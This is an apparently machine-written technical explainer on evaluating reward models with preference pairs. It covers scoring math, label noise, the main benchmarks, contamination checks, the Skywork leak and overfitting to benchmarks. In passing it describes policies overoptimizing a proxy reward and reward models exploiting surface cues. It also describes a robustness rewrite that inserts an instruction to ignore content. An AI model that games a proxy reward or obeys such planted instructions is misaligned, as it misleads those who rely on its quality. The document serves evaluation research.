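# Requirements on preference pairs used to evaluate reward models

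## What reward-model benchmarks measure and why they need better pairs than training does

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a response to a prompt with a single number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers of language models use reward models in place of human readers, who could not keep up with the volume of text that a training run produces. Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, with the better response labeled "chosen" and the worse one labeled "rejected".

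Preference pairs are also the usual way to test a finished reward model. A benchmark is a published set of pairs meant only for testing, and its main metric is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. A slice of a training set has the same format but makes a poor test, because training and testing use each label differently.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

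Most reward models begin as language models. In the standard design, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes, developers add a small linear layer that reads the language model's internal state at the last token of the response and outputs a score. They then need a rule that connects scores to recorded choices. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write *x* for the prompt, *y_c* for the chosen response, *y_r* for the rejected one and *r* for the score. The probability that the chosen response wins is

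$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimizing this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) = \log\big(1 + e^{\,r(x,y_r) - r(x,y_c)}\big)$$

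Only the difference between the two responses' scores matters. Adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged, so a score of 4.5 has meaning only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

In an invented pair, the prompt is "Which planet is closest to the Sun?", the chosen response is "Mercury" and the rejected response is "Venus". A reward model scores them 2.1 and 1.3. The gap is 0.8, the implied probability that "Mercury" is preferred is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.31, the loss would rise to 1.17, and training would push the scores back toward the right order.

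Accuracy starts from the same two scores and keeps only their order:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x_i, y_{c,i}) > r(x_i, y_{r,i})\,\big]$$

The planet pair counts as 1 with the original scores and as 0 with the exchanged ones. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The size of the gap between the scores has no effect. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports a reward model that gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it false, scored 4.47. That pair counts as 1, just as it would if the gap were five points. A longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66, higher than the correct one.

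### What the scores are for

Reward models became important through their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Lambert describes it, developers first train a language model that can follow instructions, then collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model, called the policy, against the reward model's scores. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm for the last step, works in rounds. In each round, the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses somewhat more likely, deliberately keeping the change small. Developers also limit how far the policy may drift from its starting point. The score is only a proxy for quality, and with enough optimization it can keep rising while the responses stop improving or get worse, which researchers call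 overoptimization.

Best-of-N sampling does not train the policy. As *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines it, the language model produces N responses to a prompt and the system outputs the one with the highest reward. This takes little compute, and according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), choosing among 32 samples shifts a model's output about as far from its starting distribution as PPO does. Researchers therefore often use it as a stand-in for full RLHF.

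Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy straight on fixed preference pairs, and the result contains a reward model implicitly:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here π is the trained policy, π_ref is the model it started from, and β is a constant that sets how strongly training keeps π close to π_ref. The term Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, and the preferred response is the one whose probability training has raised by the larger factor. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) used this to put DPO-trained chat models on the same leaderboard as ordinary reward models. When they left π_ref out of the calculation, the average score of one such chat model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct,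 fell from 82.2% to 64.2%.

Another type, the generative reward model, writes a critique of the responses and then a verdict. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) scores such a model by whether its verdict matches the label, so accuracy can be measured even without a numerical score.

### Why training forgives a bad label

If someone swaps the labels on the planet pair in a training set of 100,000 pairs, so that Venus becomes the chosen answer, the mistake shifts the model slightly in the wrong direction. Every other pair that sets a true fact against a false one counteracts that shift. Developers commonly make a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting, so the model has little chance to memorize the mislabeled pair.

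Random labeling errors do less harm than one might expect, even when there are many of them. Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, and a faulty script then flips 30% of all labels at random. A now wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the recorded comparisons. The score gap that best fits the data shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49, but A still scores higher, as it would at any flip rate below 50%.

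Experiments show the same pattern. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), reward-model performance held steady until 30–40% of the training labels were wrong, while the predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5, as the shrinking gap implies. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an average of 0.843 on RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues' benchmark, for a reward model trained on clean labels and 0.757 for one trained with half its labels arbitrary, a real but modest loss for that much label noise.

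In the theoretical model of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable improvement in a policy grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted drift from the starting policy. Noisy labels change only a constant in that law. Their construction averages out the noise by comparing every response in a set with every other, scoring each by the share of comparisons it wins, and picking the top one. As the set grows, the expected shortfall of the pick against the best response shrinks to zero, even though individual comparisons remain unreliable.

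Training tolerates label errors only up to a point, and the damage depends more on which labels are wrong than on how many. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with some labels swapped. Swapping 10% at random lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Swapping 30%, all among the pairs with the narrowest margins, nearly destroyed the signal. In the smaller model, it reversed 40% of preferences, close to the 44% reversed by swapping half of all labels at random. The same number of swaps among the clearest pairs reversed 23%. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), the fifth of the training data with the weakest preferences also noticeably hurt the reward model, and flipping those labels helped. Human annotators probably err most on close pairs too, so random flipping somewhat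 overstates how much real noise training can tolerate.

A developer can still train a useful reward model on individually unreliable labels, but evaluation needs clean ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* kept its validation labels clean throughout. Without them, nobody could have measured how well the models recovered the true preferences.

### Why a test does not

Nothing in a benchmark corrects the label on the swapped planet pair. Scoring treats the label as true, so a reward model loses the point for ranking Mercury first and gains it for ranking Venus first.

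*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement between annotators of only about 63% on the Anthropic data that Wu trained on, and Wu's own participants matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time. The data have served for years in training, but Lambert and colleagues put the highest accuracy a reward model can reach when tested on them at between 60% and 70%, because annotators disagree about the rest. They give the same range for an older set of summary comparisons from OpenAI.

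Their leaderboard suggests that such a test can do little to distinguish between reward models. The seven best openly available models averaged between 71.4% and 75.3% on four older test sets, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. On a newer set of deliberately tricky pairs, the same seven ranged from 57.2% to 76.8%. The model with the highest average on the old sets scored 58.1% on the tricky ones, not far above guessing. Some of this difference must come from the sets measuring different things, but Lambert and colleagues cite noise as one reason for giving the old sets half weight in the overall score.

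Benchmarks also rank reward models, and the gaps between ranks are small. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, the models in eighth to fifteenth place lie within 1.4 points of one another, and the last three are 0.1 point apart. The overall score is the plain average of six domain scores. One domain has only 160 prompts, so a single prompt in it moves the overall score by about 0.1 point, enough to close the gap between thirteenth and fourteenth place.

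A useful test pair must be hard enough to separate the models being compared, as well as correctly labeled. On RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, many of which compare a strong language model's response with a much weaker model's, the same seven reward models scored between 96.9% and 99.4%, a spread of nine prompts out of 358. Such obvious pairs may still teach an untrained model something, but they don't help anyone choose among reward models once every serious candidate gets them right.

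### The main benchmarks

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench as the first benchmark dedicated to reward models, with 2,985 prompts in four categories:

- Chat (358 prompts) asks for the better of two open-ended answers.
- Chat Hard (456) contains trick questions and answers that look good but respond to a slightly different instruction.
- Safety (740) rewards refusing dangerous or offensive requests, and also answering harmless ones that merely contain alarming words.
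- Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code with buggy code in six programming languages, and correct mathematical solutions with wrong ones.

Three successors followed within the year. Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench to test whether reward models detect small errors and avoid favoring attractive style, so they wrote each response in three styles. Zhou and colleagues took the prompts for RMB mainly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), by Frick and colleagues, has one part with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, and another with answers that a program can check. RewardBench 2 came in 2025, with harder items and mostly unpublished prompts.

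| Benchmark | Introduced by | Size | Source of prompts | Source of labels | Responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Lambert and colleagues, March 2024 | 2,985 prompts | Existing test sets for language models | Semi-automatic construction, then manual checks | 2 |
| RM-Bench | Liu and colleagues, October 2024 | 1,327 prompts | Existing test sets | Human checks; unit tests and answer keys for code and math | 6 (3 chosen, 3 rejected) |
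| RMB | Zhou and colleagues, October 2024 | 3,197 prompts, over 18,000 pairs | Real users, mainly WildChat | Ratings by GPT-4 | 2, or one winner and several losers |
| PPE, human preference | Frick and colleagues, October 2024 | 16,038 pairs | Chatbot Arena users | Those users' votes | 2 |
| PPE, correctness | Frick and colleagues, October 2024 | 2,555 prompts | Five existing test sets | Answer keys, unit tests and rule checks | 32 |
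| RewardBench 2 | Malik and colleagues, June 2025 | 1,865 prompts | About 70% unpublished user prompts from WildChat | Varies by domain: programs, language-model judges, votes, manual checks | 4, one of them correct (except in the Ties domain) |

All five were still in use in autumn 2026. In September, Wang and colleagues tested on RewardBench 2, PPE, RMB and RM-Bench, along with JudgeBench, a test for language models that act as judges. In October, Su and colleagues reported results on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, RMB and JudgeBench, among others. Two papers from November use both the original RewardBench and RM-Bench. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, call both benchmarks "widely used" and report a lead over GPT-4o of 81.1 to 79.6 on the average of the two. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) swaps the sizes of two RewardBench categories, listing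 1,431 items for Safety and 740 for Reasoning, so the sizes in Lambert and colleagues are the ones to use when recomputing a weighted average.

### What a test pair has to satisfy

A fair test of a reward model needs prompts that were not in its training data. Lambert and colleagues warned that some models might have trained on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench, the two public test sets behind the Chat category of their benchmark. Malik and colleagues add that if a benchmark borrows prompts from the evaluations that developers later run on the policy, any agreement between the two results is suspect.

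The format of some pairs, especially in Reasoning, might also reveal which response is better. The mathematical pairs match human reference solutions with wrong solutions written by a language model, so a reward model could in principle pick the winner by its writing style. The two responses need to differ in the quality being tested, but by little enough that good reward models sometimes fail, and they need to be as similar as possible in every other way.

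RewardBench also did not use collected human preferences for most of its subsets, and instead built the pairs semi-automatically and then validated them by hand. However the pairs are made, a person or an automated check has to verify that the chosen response is better, to a standard that training data seldom meet.

RewardBench does not list the number of items among its limitations, though it could have. Its smallest subset has 28 prompts, so a single answer changes the score on that subset by 3.6 percentage points.

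Last, Lambert and colleagues left open whether a higher score on RewardBench correlates with a better policy after training. Frick and colleagues treat the quality of that policy as the ultimate test of any reward model. Measuring it directly means training and evaluating a new language model for every candidate reward model. This is too expensive to do routinely, which is the main reason for testing on preference pairs. A benchmark can stand in for the full procedure only if its builders have run that procedure on at least some reward models and compared the results with the benchmark scores.

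## Choosing prompts and keeping them out of training data

The builder of a benchmark must choose prompts that don't overlap with the data developers use to train reward models or with the tests they later run on the finished policy. Overlap with the training data can make a reward model look better than it is. If the prompts overlap with the policy's tests, the benchmark's scores can seem to predict the policy's performance better than they do.

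### What each overlap distorts

If a reward model's training data includes the planet question from the previous section, with "Mercury" as the chosen answer, the model may rank the test pair correctly from memory. Its accuracy would then overstate how well it handles unfamiliar questions. Only reward models trained on the question benefit, so the leak can change how the models rank against each other as well as their scores.

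Overlap between the benchmark's prompts and the policy's tests can inflate the correlation between benchmark scores and the quality of the policy's answers. Malik and colleagues calculated this correlation for RewardBench 2 using 113 reward models. They had each model pick the best of 16 answers to every question in seven standard tests (best-of-N sampling) and graded the picks. If RewardBench 2 had contained the same algebra problems as one of those tests, reward models that happened to score the correct answers highest would have done better on both. The correlation would have risen, but the increase would not have shown that the benchmark predicts results on other algebra problems.

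PPE comes close to this situation. Its correctness part takes questions from five public tests, and two of them, MATH (competition mathematics) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check), are also among the seven that Malik and colleagues used. They report that PPE and other benchmarks also correlate well with best-of-N results, but shared questions may account for some of PPE's correlation.

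Builders still need prompts that resemble the policy's work, since mismatched prompts weaken prediction in their own way, as a later section explains.

### Three sources of prompts

Most builders have reused prompts from existing tests, as in RewardBench, RM-Bench and the correctness part of PPE. These prompts often come with answer keys or unit tests, which make labeling easy. But many of the prompts have been public for years, and developers use some of the same tests to grade policies, so both kinds of overlap are likely. According to Malik and colleagues, RM-Bench, the multilingual M-RewardBench and the robustness benchmark reWordBench also all draw on RewardBench's prompts, so a leak of those prompts affects all four benchmarks. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) takes its prompts from the validation sets of existing datasets, because developers usually leave those out of training.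 This lowers the risk somewhat, provided that every developer follows the convention.

Another option is to collect new conversations from the public. For the human-preference part of PPE, Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 20 well-known models. They removed duplicates, personal information and conversations that a moderation tool flagged as harmful, then kept 16,038 votes from 6,120 people. Because the set excludes the flagged conversations, it can hardly test whether a reward model favors refusing dangerous requests.

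Frick and colleagues accept that their benchmark, PPE, may leak into training data. They say they can repeat the collection at any time, which would undo most of the damage and bring in newer models and prompts. But a new set has different items, so old and new scores are not comparable until someone retests the older reward models. PPE's human preference data comes from Chatbot Arena, whose users also judged the trained policies when the team checked whether PPE predicts policy quality. That suits a developer who wants to please those users, but it is weaker evidence for anyone else.

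A builder can also use human prompts that nobody has published. RMB and RewardBench 2 both take prompts from WildChat, but only RewardBench 2 uses unpublished ones. RMB's come from the public training portion, so Malik and colleagues do not count them as unseen. Public prompts can end up in the data used to train models. For example, *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open language model, lists 100,000 prompts from public WildChat conversations among those for preference tuning.

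### How RewardBench 2 selected its prompts

RewardBench 2 uses unreleased WildChat queries, which users had consented to share, in four of its six domains: Focus (495 prompts), Factuality (475), Math (183) and Precise Instruction Following (160). These domains contain 1,313 of the 1,865 prompts, or about 70%. The 450 Safety prompts come from CoCoNot, a published dataset of requests that a model should not simply comply with. The team wrote the 102 Ties prompts by hand, with some help from AI models.

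To sort the WildChat queries, Malik and colleagues annotated them with QuRater, a model that rates text quality, and used a topic classifier to identify each query's domain. They then inspected the results manually.

For Precise Instruction Following, the team added a constraint to each query, such as answering without the letter "u". They checked by hand that each constraint suited its query, since a rule about naming variables, for example, makes sense only for coding questions. They also dropped the most stringent constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because models could satisfy them only by writing worse answers. For Safety, they left out four CoCoNot categories where developers disagree about the right behavior, including subjective questions and requests that treat the model as human.

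RewardBench 2 used software from the Tulu 3 project to make sure that its prompts did not overlap with twenty widely used tests for language models. Further manual checks and filtering cut the first full set from about 3,000 prompts to 1,865.

Comparing the prompts with twenty tests protects only against overlap with the tests used to evaluate the policy. Using unpublished prompts protects against overlap with training data, but these prompts make up 70% of the set, and the protection is much weaker for prompts from CoCoNot. The WildChat queries also lost this protection when the team released the benchmark.

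### How overlap checks work

Most checks look for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes). *Tulu 3* uses runs of eight. For a test prompt *t* and a training prompt *s*, the overlap is

$$\text{overlap}(t,s) = \frac{\text{number of tokens in } t \text{ that lie in an 8-gram also found in } s}{\text{number of tokens in } t}$$

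The check flags the test prompt if the result is above 50%. Tulu 3 treats a training dataset as contaminated if the check flags more than 2% of the items in any test. The paper compares only prompts, because people who build training sets often replace the original responses with model-generated ones.

If the training data contain a copy of a 24-word arithmetic problem with one number changed, at word 20, the first 19 words still match. The last four words also match but don't count, because they are too few to form an 8-gram. The overlap is 19/24, or 79%, and the check flags the problem. If the copy has different numbers at words 8 and 16 instead, the unchanged runs are seven, seven and eight words long. Only the last run counts, so the overlap falls to 33% and the check does not flag the problem. The check could never flag the question "Which planet is closest to the Sun?", even if the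 training data contained an exact copy, because the question has only seven words.

Other teams use different settings. *Tmax* (2026) flags a training task if it shares even one 13-gram with a test. Longer n-grams produce fewer accidental matches but miss more altered copies. *Optimsyn* (2026) uses 5-grams with a threshold of 0.3, which catches more copies and probably more accidental matches. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives rare n-grams more weight, so a stock phrase like "what is the difference between" adds little to the overlap. Because these rules differ, readers can learn little from a claim of "no overlap" unless they know which rule was used.

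No n-gram check can catch a thorough paraphrase, such as "Name the planet that orbits nearest our star." To find paraphrases, developers use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. *Optimsyn* removes items with a similarity above 0.85 to any test item. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) looks for paraphrases between 0.75 and 0.95 and leaves anything above 0.95 to its text-matching stage. Two texts with a similarity of 0.80 would therefore count as a possible paraphrase under the second rule but not the first.

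Embeddings have the opposite weakness to n-grams, because they also match texts that only share a topic. The Tulu 3 team tried both methods and had trouble using embeddings to tell paraphrases from questions that were only similar. They found n-grams more useful, partly because these caught math problems that differed only in their numbers. *Tulu 3* reports removing 11.3% of one public mathematics dataset because of matches with MATH.

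Both methods need access to the training data, but reward models start from language models whose training data are often secret. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests the language model directly, by giving a base model (one not further trained as an assistant) a few items from a test and letting it continue the text. Across 20 tests and four public base models, some of the models wrote out other items from the same test, with their answers. A reward model built on such a base model could have memorized benchmark items that appear nowhere in its preference data.

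### Shared prompts, shared pairs and shared sources

A reward model that trains on a benchmark prompt with different responses learns something about the question, perhaps including the right answer, but not which benchmark response was preferred. If the training data contain the full pair, with both responses and the label, the model can memorize which response is preferred without understanding either. One possible sign of this is agreement with incorrect labels, which appears in the later Skywork-Reward-V2 models.

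Training data and a benchmark can also come from the same source without having any items in common. The reward model is then trained on questions with the same style and labeling habits as the benchmark's. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites surveys that found shared sources to be among the most common forms of leakage, and notes that datasets derived from a benchmark can pass on its contents even when no item matches exactly.

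Training on data that shares a prompt source with the evaluation set doesn't always help a reward model much. CoCoNot supplied the Safety prompts in RewardBench 2, and *Tulu 3* also lists it as a source of preference-tuning data, although not every listed prompt went into every version of those data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five starting points on either the Tulu preference data or another set, Skywork. On Safety, the Tulu-trained models scored lower than the Skywork-trained ones all five times, by 5.2 to 9.1 points. Other differences between the datasets outweighed any advantage from the shared source.

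### The Skywork case

The best-documented leak in this field involved the training data for *Skywork-Reward*. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assembled about 80,000 preference pairs from public sources and trained two reward models on them. The larger model, with 27 billion parameters, ranked first on RewardBench. While the team was writing its paper, RewardBench's maintainers reported that about 5,000 of the training prompts might overlap with the benchmark.

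The prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset that Llama 3.1 405B generated using the Magpie method. In this method, a chat model receives only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, then generates both the message and a reply. The RewardBench maintainers suspect that Llama was trained on the prompts and reproduced them, but nobody has confirmed this. Some RewardBench prompts come from LLMBar, a test for language-model judges, which took some of its own prompts from Alpaca, a popular training set. A prompt could therefore have passed from Alpaca into both the benchmark and the training data without anyone copying the benchmark.

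Liu, Zeng and colleagues ran the maintainers' n-gram script on their data and on two other popular preference datasets. The table shows how many RewardBench prompts had a match longer than seven words, and how many training prompts met the script's criteria for contamination.

| Training data | RewardBench prompts with a match | Share of RewardBench | Contaminated training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
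| Preference 700K | 800 | 26.8% | 15,349 |
| Skywork 80K, first version | 673 | 22.5% | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, second version | 460 | 15.4% | 445 |
| Nectar | 381 | 12.8% | 2,394 |

For the second version, the team removed every pair with a contaminated prompt from Magpie Ultra, leaving about 77,000 pairs. This eliminated 92% of the contaminated training prompts but reduced the number of RewardBench items with a match by only 32%. Many of the deleted prompts must have matched the same few benchmark items, or items that other parts of the data also matched. The team considers the remaining matches scattered and probably harmless. An eight-word match can also be a coincidence, especially in a long prompt, so some of the 673 may not be real contamination.

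It is easy to work out the most that such a leak could add to a score. Let *A* be the accuracy that a reward model would have without the leak, and *p* the share of items that it has memorized perfectly. If the memorized items are no harder or easier than the rest, the reported accuracy is

$$A' = p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\,A = A + p\,(1-A)$$

With 673 of 2,985 items memorized, *p* is 0.225. A clean accuracy of 85% becomes 0.85 + 0.225 × 0.15, or about 88.4%. This gain of 3.4 points is more than enough to change the order at the top of a leaderboard. Better reward models gain less, because they would have answered more of the leaked items correctly anyway. At a clean accuracy of 93%, the gain is 1.6 points. These figures apply to plain accuracy over all items. RewardBench averages over categories, so the effect on its scores would depend on which categories the leaked items are in.

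Liu, Zeng and colleagues retrained both reward models on the cleaned data with the same settings, and both averages went up.

| Reward model | Training data | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | First version | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| 8B | Cleaned | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
| 27B | First version | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
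| 27B | Cleaned | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |

If the matched prompts had been inflating the scores, removing them should have lowered the averages. The category scores show no consistent sign of memorization either. The score on Chat Hard, which contains the LLMBar prompts, fell by 1.5 points for the larger model and rose by 1.1 for the smaller one. Removing every pair with a matched prompt, including those outside Magpie Ultra, also hardly changed the results.

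A likely explanation is how Magpie Ultra was made. Llama wrote new responses to the prompts, and another reward model, ArmoRM, labeled the better response. The training data therefore contained RewardBench's prompts but not its responses or labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's preferences, in which case training on them would have lowered the score. They checked the prompts by hand and saw nothing obviously unusual, so this remains a guess.

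Two other comparisons also suggest that the leak had little effect. The same base models averaged only 86.9% and 88.1% when the team trained them on Preference 700K, which has more matches. On RewardBench 2, whose prompts are mostly unpublished, Malik and colleagues measured 75.8% for the original 27B model and 75.3% for the cleaned one. If the original model's RewardBench score had been due to leaked prompts, it should have scored clearly below the cleaned model on RewardBench 2.

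The paper reports only one pair of scores per model, so differences of half a point could come from chance variation between training runs. The retraining also used a small validation set to decide when to stop, which may have helped a little. The case shows that prompt overlap does not necessarily raise a score, but it does not show that leaks of full pairs are harmless. For those leaks, the bound of 3.4 points is a much more realistic estimate.

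### Tuning to a benchmark without copying it

A developer can overfit to a public benchmark without training on any of it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* distinguishes "benchleaking", in which test items enter the training data, from "benchmaxxing", in which developers optimize toward a benchmark without seeing its test set. A team can innocently overfit a reward model by training twenty versions, testing them all on RewardBench and keeping the best.

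Luck alone makes the best-scoring of the twenty versions look better than it is. At 90% accuracy on 2,985 items, the standard error is about 0.55 points. If the versions were equally good and their errors independent, the best would score about one point above its true accuracy on average. Versions of one model share many errors, so the actual gain from luck is smaller. But a team can also select for consistent quirks of the benchmark, such as a bias toward certain formatting, and the gain from that isn't limited to about one point.

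After releasing their reward models, Liu, Zeng and colleagues filtered the data further with several language models, which raised the larger model's RewardBench score from 93.8% to 96.8%. They held the new version back, partly because they could not tell whether the higher score reflected a better reward model or overfitting.

Comparing scores on RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2, is one way to look for such tuning in other teams' models. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two benchmarks for 17 of their own reward models, which they had not tuned to either one. The scores agreed less closely for outside models, which they see as a possible sign that developers had optimized for the original RewardBench.

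That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the team deliberately made three of the 17 models bad by training them on reversed preferences. A few models that do badly on everything will raise any correlation. Without those three, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.90. The outside models are mostly strong and close together, so their scores would agree less even if nobody had tuned anything.

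In the same tables, Malik and colleagues compare a reward model trained on the Skywork data alone with one trained on the Skywork and Tulu data together, using the same base model, learning rate and number of passes. Adding the Tulu data lowered the RewardBench score from 87.1 to 85.9 but raised the RewardBench 2 score from 65.8 to 68.0. This hints more directly that the Skywork data suited the older benchmark unusually well. If so, other developers who train on these data get models tuned to RewardBench even if they never run it. But this is a single comparison, and the differences are small.

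### Rewriting the test items

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 kinds of rewrites to RewardBench's items and tests ten of the leaderboard's top reward models on the original and rewritten versions. The rewrites should not change which response is better. Some are mild, such as adding quotation marks or typing errors, while others are meant to mislead the model, such as code comments that call the correct program bad. The table shows accuracy before and after rewriting for three of the models. The two Skywork models are the versions trained on the cleaned data.

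| Rewrite | Skywork 8B | Skywork 27B | InternLM2 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the prompt and responses | 91% → 92% | 79% → 77% | 92% → 91% |
| Typing errors (neighboring keys) | 91% → 87% | 83% → 66% | 88% → 82% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91% → 75% | 83% → 68% | 88% → 80% |
| Chosen response placed above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91% → 82% | 79% → 64% | 92% → 83% |
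| Answer formats exchanged in math pairs | 95% → 73% | 91% → 71% | 94% → 95% |
| "Bad" after each line of correct code, "good" after each line of wrong code | 93% → 22% | 80% → 39% | 96% → 56% |

The starting figures differ between rows because some rewrites apply only to certain items. They also differ from leaderboard scores because Wu and colleagues average over items instead of categories.

The clearest case of fitting to RewardBench itself involves answer formats. In all of its math pairs, the chosen response puts the final answer in a box, while the rejected response puts it under a heading that reads "Answer", so a reward model can score well by preferring boxes. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, both Skywork models lost roughly 20 points. InternLM2 lost none, so its scores apparently depended on the mathematics, or at least on something other than the box.

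Rewriting the items also changes how the models rank. Of the seven conventional reward models, the one with the highest accuracy on the original items lost first place after 18 of the 28 rewrites. A developer who picks the top model on the leaderboard may therefore be choosing the one that best fits RewardBench's wording.

The drops measure more than tuning, however, because some reward models may be sensitive to wording on any test, even one that is new to them. In the same paper, Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model on a public dataset with mostly default settings, and this model had no place on the leaderboard. Paraphrasing the Chat, Chat Hard and Safety items lowered its score by about 9 points, weighted by category size, compared with 8 to 16 points for the three models in the table. Ordinary sensitivity to wording could therefore explain more than half of even the largest drop.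 A cleaner test would apply the same rewrites to a new benchmark and check whether the leaderboard models lose less there.

The paraphrases may also be flawed. A language model wrote them, and Wu and colleagues made only small-scale manual checks that the meaning was preserved. If a paraphrase removes the subtle error from a rejected response, preferring that response is no longer a mistake by the reward model.

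### Weighing the defenses

The strongest protection against copying is a hidden test set, where the organizers keep the items or the labels private and run the test for everyone. Hiding only the labels is enough to prevent a reward model from memorizing which response won. But outsiders cannot check hidden labels for errors, which are common enough in preference pairs to matter. Secrecy also does not prevent tuning, because teams learn a little about the set from every score the organizers return. *BAITBENCH* lists repeated testing on the same held-out data as a form of contamination. Organizers can limit the number of submissions. A team can also restrict itself, as the Tulu 3 team did by reserving a group of tests and not looking at the scores during development.

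*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, also lists encryption and canary strings among the defenses. A canary string is a unique piece of text that builders put in benchmark files so that developers can find those files and exclude them from training data. A canary string would not have helped in the Skywork case, because the prompts probably reached the training data through a language model's output rather than through a benchmark file.

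Refreshing the set deals with both copying and tuning, since nobody can have fitted a model to items that did not yet exist. New Chatbot Arena votes bring new prompts to PPE's human-preference part. For the correctness part, Frick and colleagues propose adding verifiable tests as they become standard, but developers will also use those tests to grade policies. Adding them therefore reduces overlap with old training data but increases overlap with the policy's tests.

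When none of this is possible, developers can at least adjust the score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes recomputing it with every leaked item marked wrong. This is too harsh for preference pairs. In the worked example above, the reported 88.4% would become 65.8%, far below the true 85%, because the model would have ranked most of the leaked pairs correctly without any leak. Reporting accuracy separately for matched and unmatched items is fairer. In the example, it would give 100% and 85%, and the gap would show the problem. Builders should check that the two groups are equally hard, because a difference in difficulty could also cause a gap.

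The easiest defense for someone choosing among existing benchmarks is to compare dates. A reward model cannot have trained on prompts first published after its developers collected their data. The prompts must also be newer than the training data of the language model it is built on and of any model that wrote its training data. The prompts' publication dates matter more than the benchmark's, because a new benchmark can reuse old prompts. PPE appeared in October 2024, but its MATH problems date from 2021, so a reward model from early 2024 could have trained on them.

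## Producing response pairs that differ subtly or obviously

The cheapest way to produce a response pair is to have a strong language model write the chosen response and a weak one write the rejected response, and Liu and colleagues note that builders often do this for that reason. Such pairs are easy to label, but they are also easy for reward models to rank, often for reasons that have little to do with the quality the benchmark is meant to measure.

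### Why a strong answer against a weak one makes an easy pair

Suppose that a reward model's score is the sum of two parts: *q* for the content of a response and *s* for surface features such as length and formatting. The gap between the two responses is then

$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = (q_c - q_r) + (s_c - s_r)$$

A strong model's answer is usually more accurate than a weak model's, and also longer, tidier and more fluent. A reward model can therefore rank the pair correctly even if it has learned to recognize only the difference in accuracy or only the difference in style. To test its judgment of content, a builder has to make the better answer only slightly more accurate than the other, and equal or worse in style.

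Language models tend to reuse stock phrases or state the final answer in a fixed way. If one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, a reward model can also pick the chosen response just by recognizing which model wrote it.

Each of RewardBench's math pairs contains a correct solution written by a human and a wrong one written by a version of GPT-4 without RLHF, so the two tend to differ in length as well as correctness. The human solutions are usually shorter because people skip steps they can do in their heads. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured an average of 219 tokens for the human solutions and 407 for machine-written ones.

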